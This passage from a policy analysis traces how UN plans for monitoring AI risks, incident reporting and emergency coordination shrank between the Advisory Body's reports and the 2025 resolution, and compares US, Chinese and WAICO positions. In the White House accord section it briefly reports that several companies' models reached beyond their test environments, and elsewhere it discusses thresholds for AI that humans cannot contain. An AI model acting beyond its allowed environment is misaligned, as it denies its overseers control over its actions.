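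The most serious difficulty comes from the members' own warning, in paragraph 206 of the final report, that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that if the world waits for a threat to appear, any response may come too late. They proposed continued scientific assessment and dialogue so that the world would not be surprised. This is only a partial remedy, because the world could see a threat coming and still lack the means to respond.

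### The survey of 348 experts

The advisory body's only numbers came from a survey it called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 experts in 68 countries. The office invited people from its own networks and those of the advisory body's members, including participants in the deep dives, and added others whom early respondents recommended. Half of the respondents came from the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States. The survey collected a broad range of informed opinions, but its sample was not random, and people who already know the advisory body may be unusually interested in governing AI.

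Among respondents, 71% said they were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months. Half said their concern had grown in the previous three months, and almost none said it had fallen. Respondents from Africa were the most worried, averaging 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.93 for the Western group. Women were more worried than men about every kind of harm listed. Most respondents also expected technical change to speed up (74%) and people to adopt AI faster (89%).

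The UN AI Advisory Body also asked about 14 kinds of harm. The table shows the share of respondents who were concerned or very concerned about some of them.

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
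| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | Under half |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems, such as a market crash | Under half |

An international off-switch would be most useful against the two kinds of harm that worried respondents least. Most of the other harms are slower or deliberate, and a scientific panel or a discussion among governments seems a natural place to start with them. A member who preferred light institutions could therefore find support in the survey. But a terrorist attack aided by AI would also be an emergency, and 72% of respondents were worried about malicious use by terrorist groups.

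This supports only limited conclusions, because respondents were looking ahead to November 2025. If an emergency capacity takes three years to build, a decision to begin in 2024 should depend on what people expect from 2027 onward, which the survey did not cover. There was already an early sign of change in the responses of those who were very concerned about unintended harm. One in six of them mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as likely to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

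The survey's questions covered the pace of change, the kinds of harm and the people most at risk, but the advisory body reported none about whether the world needed an agency, a reporting duty or an emergency team. The 71% figure is good evidence that experts wanted someone to act soon, but it does not help in choosing between a panel and something stronger.

A second survey, on AI's benefits, gives some indirect support to the members' priorities. In August 2024, more than 120 people rated 13 obstacles to poorer countries using AI for economic growth and development. Poor communications infrastructure ranked first and the lack of international governance and standards ranked last, though most respondents still considered that lack important. This fits the members' decision to devote three of their seven recommendations to sharing AI's benefits. The survey ended only ten days before the final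 report was due, so it is very unlikely to have caused that decision.

### How members defended the choice

At the news conference launching the final report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the advisory body, said an agency was not needed for now. But he added that the recommendation was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

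Artigas made a similar argument the next day in an interview with PBS, *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024). Artigas described the proposals as agile instruments that could evolve with the technology, and noted that governments can also influence companies through market incentives, oversight and treaties. Artigas said it was unacceptable to wait until harm was done before acting. The first step, in Artigas's view, was to win the support of member states, and society should start the discussion even if they did not adopt all the recommendations.

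By November, Artigas was giving a different reason. Burleigh (2024), in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international*, reported from a conference in New York that Artigas thought existing groups, treaties and guidelines already covered much of the ground. Her examples were the Geneva Convention for AI in defence and the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property. She also thought a new body would require a huge reorganisation.

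This goes further than the final report, which leaves the question open by saying that nobody has yet made the case for an agency. If existing bodies already do the work, there is much less need to revisit that question. The examples are also easy ones, because states have long had rules on war and copyright that lawyers can try to apply to AI. Neither the laws of war nor a copyright agency would help much if a faulty AI update caused blackouts in three countries. The members had themselves written that many UN entities deal with some part of AI governance but that none covers it comprehensively.

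Gill and Artigas were the envoy and the co-chair, so it was partly their job to defend the result, and their remarks do not show what the other 37 members thought. In its conclusion, the advisory body admitted being torn between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition". It wrote that it had resolved to do both, with a comprehensive vision that states could carry out step by step, but it did not provide a first step for its vision of emergency response.

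### What remained of monitoring, reporting and emergency response

The final report divided the work of function 6 among several recommendations and left part of it out. The table compares the two reports.

| Task | Interim report, 2023 | Final report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | Regular reports on risks, ratings of AI models, and checks on compliance with international law | The scientific panel publishes an annual report and ad hoc reports on new risks, and keeps a "watching brief" |
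| Incident reporting | A global capability, with the IAEA and the WHO as examples | Participants in the policy dialogue voluntarily share serious incidents |
| Emergency coordination | A shared capacity with off-switches, which states maintain together | No body has this task |
| Verification and enforcement | Arrangements that take more than 36 months to set up | No body has this task, though a future agency might |

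The proposals kept more of the monitoring function than of incident reporting or emergency response. The panel would have 30 to 50 members, serving as volunteers in their personal capacity for an initial three to five years. They would meet online, and in person perhaps twice a year. Each year they would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and say where scientists agree and where they need more research. They could also issue ad hoc reports, particularly when new risks emerge.

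The panel would monitor risks by reading and summarising. It would not necessarily do its own research, and the recommendation gives it no power to demand information from companies. Its ad hoc reports are the closest thing to an alarm, and could be valuable if, for example, several laboratories published evidence that a new type of model was unusually good at designing pathogens. But the recommendation sets no deadline for such a report, and volunteers with other jobs will struggle to produce one in days.

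Separately, the UN AI Advisory Body proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would monitor whether the world had come to need a stronger institution. It suggested that the panel commission research on this for its quarterly digests. This looks like an oversight, because recommendation 1 reserves the digests for ways in which AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, and a government searching for a warning about uncontrollable AI would not think to look there.

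The proposal for incident reporting shrank more. Under recommendation 2c, participants in the dialogue would voluntarily tell one another about serious AI incidents, but only those that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies" to deal with them. That threshold excludes near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to learn from because nobody has been hurt and the cause may still be there. Reporting would also require a government to admit in front of its rivals that its agencies had struggled to cope, which few will volunteer to do.

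The imaginary blackout near Mombasa, in which a Canadian company's faulty update disabled safety checks in a Kenyan power network, would probably not qualify, because the power came back after three hours and no state agency had to do anything beyond its usual work. Even if Kenya decided to mention the incident, it might have to wait up to six months for the next meeting, and meanwhile Chile and Poland would have the same update on their networks.

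The dialogue could still lead to something better. The members suggested it might hold workshops on the thresholds for tracking and reporting AI incidents, which would begin to supply the definition the interim report lacked. They also saw it as a place to debate stronger rules, such as a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can contain.

The members did not assign emergency coordination to anyone. This is surprising, because they gave the need to detect and respond to cross-border incidents as one reason for governing AI globally. They came closest when they remarked that regular meetings would build relationships and "communication lines for times of crisis". Such contacts are useful, as the Mombasa case suggests, but someone met at a conference may have changed jobs or be asleep when a crisis comes. For emergencies at nuclear plants and dams, governments usually decide in advance who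 will answer the phone.

### The AI office and its first year

The AI office would report to the Secretary-General and concentrate on civilian uses of AI. It would support the panel, the dialogue and the other new arrangements, and keep in touch with technology companies, universities and civil society. It would also advise the Secretary-General and coordinate the UN's departments and agencies so that they speak "with one voice".

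The members also listed what the office might deliver in its first year, and the list is long for a small team.

- For the panel and the dialogue, it would help recruit the scientists and organise the meetings. The dialogue's first priority would be to spell out risk thresholds and safety frameworks across countries.
- For standards, it would help three sets of international standards bodies to set up the exchange.
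- For poorer countries, it would plan the training network and the global fund, with the aim of financing the first projects within six months of the fund's creation. It would also publish an annual list of priorities for investment.
- For its own work, it would draw up a classification of governance risks, a review of AI policies around the world and a map of the organisations involved. It would report to member states every quarter and run a steering committee with other UN bodies.

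None of these tasks concerns an incident or an emergency. The discussion of risk thresholds comes closest, because governments that agree on what level of risk is unacceptable have partly agreed on what counts as an emergency. The members also wrote that the office should be in place to "respond to unforeseen developments concerning AI technology". The context suggests they meant technical breakthroughs that would require new policies. The tasks do not include appointing a duty officer, keeping a contact list or running exercises to prepare the office for faster-moving events.

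The omission is hard to explain by cost or by the lack of a treaty. The advisory body suggested that the office keep a collection of AI laws, policies and institutions from around the world, for use in the dialogue. Collecting published AI incidents would require similar work and staff, and states would not have to give up any authority. An annual exercise, in which officials from a dozen countries talk through an imaginary AI accident, would cost a few flights and a meeting room. The members did not explain the omission, but they may have thought that such details could wait until the office existed, or that even a small emergency task would alarm governments suspicious of an agency.

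### When to reopen the question

The members thought their advice might not last. They wrote in the executive summary that their calculations "may change" if risks became more acute, and in the body of the final report that the calculations "will change".

Paragraph 207 contains three possible thresholds for starting a formal process towards a stronger institution:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that humans cannot control or contain
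- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024

The thresholds differ in how easily people could agree that AI has crossed them. Traceability is the most practical, because investigators can try to find out who is running a system and either succeed or fail, though it is unclear whether one anonymous copy of a downloadable model would be enough. Superintelligence, which usually means ability far beyond that of humans, is harder to recognise, and the members did not define it or name a test for it. The first threshold requires only a "prospect", so it would give the earliest warning of the three. But researchers already disagreed in 2024 about how likely such systems were, so one government could say the world had crossed the threshold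 while another denied it.

All three thresholds depend on what AI systems are like rather than how much harm they do. AI accidents that killed hundreds of people in several countries would not meet any of them if the systems were ordinary and their owners known. The members called these thresholds "possible" and left room for others. Elsewhere they wrote that states might need to consider a stronger institution if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", which could cover such accidents.

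Nobody has the job of declaring that AI has crossed a threshold. The panel could commission research and the dialogue could discuss it, but member states would have to decide whether to begin a formal process. They would then have to negotiate, and the Advisory Body's members estimated that the harder functions would take more than three years to set up. That is a very long time to wait if developers cannot contain a system. The thresholds would work better as reasons to start preparing than as signs that it is time to act. Whether the Advisory Body was right to wait depends a good deal on whether AI has since crossed any of them.

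If states did decide to create an agency, the advisory body suggested six functions for it in paragraph 209:

- develop standards and norms for AI safety
- monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or of the laws of war
- receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, and report on serious breaches
- verify that states and others comply with their international obligations
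- coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after AI safety incidents
- promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI

The second, third and fifth of these would restore almost everything in function 6. They would also go further, because the interim report called for incidents to be reported, while this agency would also investigate them, as air accident investigators do. To do so, it would need access to a company's records and staff. The monitoring is narrower than before because it covers systems that could threaten peace or cause grave breaches, so a model that only disrupts banks might not count.

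The members named six precedents such an agency could learn from, including the IAEA, the civil aviation agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but advised against copying any of them. They did not say which of the six functions states should set up first, or whether an agency could begin with incident reports while governments were still negotiating over inspections.

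## What the General Assembly adopted and what it left out

When the advisory body published its final report, diplomats had been negotiating the Global Digital Compact for more than five months and had settled most of its section on AI in July. In the compact, governments committed to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and in August 2025 the General Assembly decided how the two would work. Neither the compact nor the 2025 decision provides for reporting AI incidents or responding to AI emergencies. Early warning came closer to adoption. The diplomats leading each negotiation included it in their first paper, but both times it was missing from the next version.

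### Early warning in the compact's drafts

The zero draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), a first text for governments to amend, was dated 1 April. Under this draft, the panel would have reported every six months, supported common methods for assessing AI and, "as necessary, provide[d] early warning". The draft did not specify what would justify a warning, who would receive it or how fast the panel had to act, but it would have given the panel a reason to issue warnings between reports. In April, the South Centre (2024), a think tank that developing countries run together, welcomed the idea as a global early warning system.

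The negotiators had removed the phrase by May, when they circulated the first revision, found in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). They made further cuts in the June revision, the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), and the July revision, the UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024).

| Draft | The panel's warnings and reports | The meeting on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | A report every six months, drawing on horizon scanning, with early warning as necessary | A yearly dialogue among experts, including staff of government AI safety institutes |
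| First revision, May | Reports at no fixed interval, drawing on horizon scanning, and work on measures to reduce risks | A yearly "contact group" of officials responsible for AI safety and governance |
| Second revision, 26 June | Annual reports, drawing on horizon scanning | A yearly dialogue among member states, with input from others |
| Third revision, 11 July | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, at no fixed interval | A dialogue among governments and others, at no fixed interval |

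The contact group in the May draft was promising for emergencies, although nobody proposed it for that purpose. Its members, officials responsible for AI safety in their own countries, would have met every year and so would at least have known whom to call. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* reports that a dialogue replaced the group in June, with "lighter language" about its role. In July the negotiators also dropped a commitment to support compatible safety standards and risk management, and kept only a general commitment to make countries' approaches to AI governance compatible.

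None of these four drafts mentions incidents or emergencies in its AI section. Elsewhere in all four, though, the negotiators called for open data systems to support early warning of disasters and crisis response, and they wanted social media users to be able to report violations of a platform's rules. They also committed governments to regular collaboration between national online safety institutions. So a government could find precedents in the compact for most of what an AI incident system would need.

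The July draft went out under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline. According to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), the objectors included the European Union, the United States and the G77 group of developing countries. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that negotiators issued a fourth revision on 28 August, only slightly different from the third, and that members objected again before the deadline the next day. These objections applied to the whole compact, so they are poor evidence of members' views on AI warnings. In September, heads of state adopted an AI section close to the July wording.

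### Which text influenced which

The zero draft already contained some version of at least six of the final report's seven recommendations. Besides the panel and the dialogue, it included a call for compatible standards, partnerships for training, a global fund and a new office in the Secretariat. The experts wrote that report between June and August, so the negotiators cannot have taken these ideas from it.

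The interim report is a more likely source, because it came out three months before the zero draft and its first function closely resembles the panel. The two efforts also had people in common, including Gill, who was a member of the advisory body and ran the office that housed its secretariat. Most plausibly, the experts' early ideas helped shape the compact's first draft, and the drafts then helped the experts judge what governments would accept. The dates fit this account but don't prove it, because people who talk regularly can pass an idea in either direction.

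The drafts also seem to support the members' claim that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation, and they do so better than the members' own report did. Between April and July 2024, governments negotiated away the fund's $100 million target, as well as a phrase about early warning that would have cost very little. By July, all that remained of the fund was an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options".

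The drafts do not show who wanted the early warning removed or why. The panel's mandate lost several harmless details at the same time, including partnerships with universities, so some of the cuts may have been made only to shorten the text.

In their final report, the members asked for slightly more than the negotiators had left in the compact: ad hoc reports on emerging risks and, in recommendation 2c, voluntary sharing of serious incidents. Both proposals came too late for the compact, but governments had a second opportunity to adopt them in 2025, when they wrote the detailed rules for the panel and the dialogue.

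### The panel's mandate

The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its record shows that it did so without a vote.

The panel is close in size and membership to what the experts recommended. It has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so.

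The first design, in the zero draft of March 2025, was for 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and a separate advisory committee of 40 elected by the Assembly, according to comments on the draft by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025). The 20 would have overseen everything the panel published. By May the plan was for a single panel of 40, appointed by an independent committee, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary from CADE, an alliance of civil society groups. The committee was gone by June. These changes took up much of the negotiation, and they matter for monitoring because governments are more likely to believe a warning from people they helped appoint. But a government may also try to keep out someone likely to embarrass it.

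The panel's work is narrower than the experts wanted. It must assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". According to the Assembly, this amounts to one annual summary report, including any thematic briefs the panel considers necessary. The report should be useful for policy but must not prescribe it.

The early warning role came back briefly in this negotiation. On 28 February 2025, the two diplomats leading it circulated the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised what they had heard from governments in January and February. In it, the panel would scan the horizon and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The diplomats stressed that the paper was not a proposal for wording, and the wording they did propose three weeks later referred only to "timely and adaptive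 outputs". CADE's summary of the May draft refers to "timely and responsive" assessments. The second revision, which the UN (2025) dated to early June, also dropped the word "timely".

The thematic briefs are all that remains of the ad hoc reports the experts proposed, and the wording leaves some doubt about when the panel may publish them. The February plan was for periodic assessments, with the "flexibility" to issue specialised briefs as well. The final wording places the briefs under the annual report. A cautious chair could conclude that a brief has to wait for that report, but the resolution does not forbid the panel from publishing one separately whenever it deems it necessary, and no state would need to consent.

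The limit to existing research may be harder to get around. The ICC had asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do its own research, and the adopted wording comes close to that, although there is no evidence that the ICC's request was the cause. If a company discovered that its new model could help intruders take over a water treatment plant, and told only its own government, the panel would have nothing to synthesise. It could consult outside experts informally, but it would have no right to see the company's tests. If the company published them, the panel could explain how serious the danger was, but could not tell governments to restrict the model.

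Apart from the briefs, the panel can raise concerns when it presents its annual report at the dialogue and when its co-chairs update the General Assembly, which they can do up to twice a year. These occasions are useful for warning about a risk that builds up over months, but they are too far apart for one that spreads overnight.

### The exclusion of military AI

The Assembly limited the resolution, the panel and the dialogue to "the non-military domain". Successive drafts widened this restriction. In early June 2025, the preamble merely described the compact as covering non-military matters. The third revision, later that month, applied the limit to the resolution itself (UN, 2025). By 17 July, the fourth revision had extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue do (UN, 2025).

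This is partly in line with the advisory body's advice, since the AI office it proposed would also have focused on civilian uses. But the use of AI in armed conflict was among the dangers that most worried the experts it surveyed.

The line between civilian and military uses is also hard to draw. Global Partners Digital (2025) warned in June that it could exclude many systems that have both. For example, a bank might use a commercial model that finds software flaws to repair its own systems, while an army might use the same model to break into a foreign power grid. The panel could presumably still study the model, but it may have to stay silent about the attack. This would be a serious gap for an incident system, because investigators often do not know at first whether a failure was an accident, a crime or a military operation. They would have to find out before they could tell whether it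 fell within the UN's remit.

### The dialogue and recommendation 2c

The General Assembly did not adopt recommendation 2c, on incident sharing. Incident sharing is absent from the elements paper of February 2025 and the drafts of March, June and July, and CADE does not mention it in its detailed summary of the May draft. It was therefore already missing before the final bargaining, and governments seem never to have negotiated over it or over the workshops on reporting thresholds that the experts had suggested.

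Only a general purpose remains. Governments and others will meet to "share best practices and lessons learned", with an agenda of seven subjects, from human rights to open-source software. The first is the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and a government could raise an incident under it. In one respect this is broader than recommendation 2c, because a government can describe a near miss as a lesson learned. But no one has asked governments to do this, and they have no common form for it or list of past cases to add to.

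The experts also wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but the Assembly settled on one annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. If each day lasted seven hours, the seven subjects would get two hours each, before subtracting time for ministers' speeches and the presentation of the panel's report. In the hypothetical blackout near Mombasa, Kenya could wait up to about a year for its turn to speak, twice as long as under the experts' proposal.

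The form of the outcome changed repeatedly during the negotiation:

- In May 2025, the plan was for a declaration on AI governance, which the General Assembly would adopt.
- In early June, it was a chapter on AI governance in the compact's own review.
- In late June, it was a separate resolution.
- In July, it was a declaration again, which governments would negotiate and companies and other groups could endorse.

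On 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's ambassador and one of the two diplomats leading the talks, sent governments the July text and gave them until 1 p.m. the next day to object. *ai governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision dated 1 August, so the fourth was evidently not final.

The adopted resolution no longer includes the declaration. The two co-chairs of each dialogue write a summary, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in 2027, will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

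A softer outcome has advantages. The ICC favoured non-binding results because participants could then exchange experience instead of negotiating wording, and officials may well talk more freely about failures when their remarks won't affect a negotiated text. But governments would still have to agree on the wording of a shared definition of an AI incident, and the resolution's first opportunity for that is the 2027 consultations.

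### The office that took the place of the AI office

The experts had recommended an office devoted to AI. Governments instead created an office for digital technology in general, which they had been planning since the zero draft of April 2024. Under that draft, the office would coordinate the UN's work on digital and emerging technology and have a presence in Geneva. By June the negotiators were calling it a "lean office". In July they asked the Secretary-General for a detailed proposal that had to cover staffing, resources and the renewal of the office's mandate.

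The compact required the new office to build on the activities and resources of the envoy's office. Guterres submitted his proposal on 8 November 2024, and the Assembly approved the office on 24 December. The envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 1 January 2025, according to UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025).

One of ODET's main tasks is to help carry out the compact, including its decisions on AI. UN ODET's *Who we are* describes the office's mandate as advancing digital cooperation that is inclusive, based on rights and respectful of national priorities, with particular emphasis on countries that risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere. That fits the advisory body's concern for countries without a say in AI governance. But it is quite different from monitoring for AI accidents, and in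 the compact governments asked the office only to help coordinate the UN's digital work.

ODET is free to keep a list of contacts or collect published incidents on its own initiative, but a manager with a small staff will usually prioritize what member states have asked for.

### Staff and money

The proposal for ODET was part of a larger budget request. In the UN's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), Guterres set out the cost of the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the compact is an annex. The report covers posts in the UN's political department as well as in ODET. The UN's budget advisory committee, which examines such requests before the Assembly decides, reported on 16 December, eight days before the vote.

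Guterres proposed creating new posts for ODET and converting existing ones. Converting a post usually means making a temporary or donor-funded job more permanent, which makes the work more secure but does not add staff.

The panel and the dialogue have less secure institutional support. In February 2025, the diplomats leading the talks envisaged a secretariat for both within the UN. In March they wanted the Secretary-General to set one up with staff from ODET, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. By June the proposal was instead for "appropriate Secretariat support", which Guterres was to arrange "within existing resources". The Assembly kept that phrase, and its resolution specifies no amount of funding or number of posts.

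In practice, "existing resources" means that people already employed by the UN take on extra work. Guterres can draw on the whole UN system, including a working group through which its agencies coordinate on AI. This is a reasonable way to organise two days of meetings and one report a year, but it is less suitable for anything that has to run continuously. Staffing a single desk day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least five full-time employees, allowing for holidays. Five people are not many for the UN, but they would have to come from another team.

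The phrase is also a weaker promise than it sounds, because the UN has been short of cash for years. Many member states pay their dues late, and the Secretariat has had to restrict hiring and spending even where the Assembly has approved a budget. ODET has its own posts, but the panel and the dialogue depend on what other offices can spare, so a shortage is likely to affect them early, through slower research support or fewer translated papers.

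Donors can fill part of the gap. The Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to contribute, for example by covering travel for participants from developing countries. Since late June 2025, the drafts had also required such contributions to be public. That is an important safeguard, because an AI company might help pay for a panel that assesses its products. Readers will still have to judge whether the money made anyone more cautious.

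A lack of money does not explain every omission. Early warning would have required only a phrase in a mandate, and incident sharing would have taken an hour or two at a meeting that governments were already going to hold. Emergency coordination, however, would have needed staff and authority that nobody had offered.

The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the compact in the session that opens in September 2027. It could then pass another resolution to restore the early warning or add incident sharing, or it could let the arrangements lapse. The table compares the two adopted texts with the advisory body's reports.

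| Function | Interim report, 2023 | Final report, 2024 | Compact, 2024 | Resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | Regular reports on risks, ratings of AI models, and checks on compliance with international law | An annual report, ad hoc reports on new risks, and a "watching brief" | A scientific panel to assess impacts, risks and opportunities | One annual report with thematic briefs, and up to two updates a year to the Assembly, on non-military AI only |
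| Incident reporting | A global capability, with the IAEA and the WHO as examples | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents in the policy dialogue | Nothing on AI incidents | Nothing specific, though governments can raise incidents as "lessons learned" |
| Emergency coordination | A shared capacity with off-switches | No body has this task | Nothing on AI emergencies | Nothing |

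## Why governments disagree about a United Nations role

The 2024 and 2025 drafts show what governments cut from the UN's plans for AI, but seldom who wanted the cuts or why. Public statements explain more. None of the main powers argues against monitoring AI for dangers, but they disagree about whether the UN should do it and whether poorer countries should first get the means to use and understand the technology.

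### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel by a recorded vote, which the United States had requested. At the start of the same meeting, it had filled two posts on another UN body without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members cast no vote. Delegations miss votes for many reasons, so their absence is hard to interpret.

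The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. The UN's summary gives no reasons for the positions of Paraguay and Tunisia. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

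The United States had been less firm six months earlier, in August 2025, when it let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus. At the same meeting, however, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

In the UN's summary of the February speeches, no speaker mentioned incidents or emergencies. The 117 votes are good evidence that governments support a panel that reads published research, but little evidence of how those governments would respond to a duty to report accidents.

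### The United States

Two American administrations have resisted new UN bodies for AI, for different reasons. The Biden administration was willing to use the UN to set goals. It introduced a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, whose concerns included poverty, health and education, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. But in the spring of 2024, during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, it told other governments that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature", in a message published by Devex, a news service on international development. In its written submission on the compact, the United States had also asked negotiators to leave some issues to the processes already dealing with them.

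This position was reasonable at the time because governments had only just opened the first AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and nobody yet knew what work they would leave undone. Calling a UN body "premature" also did not rule one out later.

Donald Trump's administration has ruled out a United Nations role. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance "must be local" because people in different places have different needs, and that rules written for each sector give companies the confidence to use AI. The administration also expects international bodies to favour burdensome rules and to come under Chinese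 influence, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The case for national regulation is strong when the alternative is a global rulebook. A hospital regulator knows more about AI in hospitals than a diplomat does, and 193 governments would take years to amend a rule that a national agency could change in months. The case is weaker for incidents that cross borders. In a statement to a UN meeting in 2025, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive", then warned of state-backed hackers disrupting energy, communications and healthcare. Local rules do not stop an attack from abroad, and each victim may see only part of it. The United States can ask its allies what they have seen, but a country with few allies and little expertise has fewer ways to learn about the rest of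 the attack.

Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", so the administration objects to part of the case for emergency planning as well as to the UN. The administration does monitor AI at home. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that, under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. A federal testing centre has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release, and the Treasury is to run a clearinghouse for software flaws.

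Emergency coordination would suffer most if the United States refused to take part, because a UN coordinator would need the US government's consent to disconnect an American data centre, whereas the panel can read American research without it. Axios concluded that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

### The White House accord

The administration's alternative is to have companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explained.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks:

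- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

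This is intrusive risk monitoring, which the UN panel cannot do. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Under the arrangements Mascellino described, an auditor who finds a dangerous fault tells the board, but nobody has to tell a foreign government whose hospitals use the model. Companies do disclose some embarrassing incidents without a treaty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta admitted that their models had reached beyond test environments, and the clause about breaking into systems followed those admissions. The number of incidents companies keep to themselves is unknown.

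### China and its new organisation

China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. Its officials argue that a few rich countries should not write the rules for everyone and turn AI governance into "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS found this position broadly consistent with China's statements since 2023. The position also suits China's interests, since rules made by consensus would dilute American influence.

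In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan that emphasised joint work on AI safety and infrastructure (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). He also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Guterres told a conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

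Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the WAICO agreement article by article. One of WAICO's purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but its functions do not include incident reporting or emergency response. They are to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, build skills, align national strategies and standards, encourage open-source research, support the UN process and work with other organisations. WAICO also covers only civilian AI. China has therefore proposed an organisation with the same gaps as the UN's arrangements.

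WAICO could fill them more easily than the UN could. Its council can create subsidiary bodies, and if it cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. That majority could in principle set up an incident desk without a new treaty. The desk would still lack information from the American companies behind many of the most capable models, unless they chose to cooperate.

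The organisation is also young. Its agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warned that its future would be in doubt if few other countries ratified it. At a Brookings meeting in July, speakers called it more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few African participants. The claim about African participation seems wrong, since ten of the 29 founding members are African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

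Within a month, WAICO had grown to 38 members. Meanwhile, the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Two rival groups could each collect incident reports from their own members, but a faulty update could affect countries in both.

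### The Group of 77 and African states

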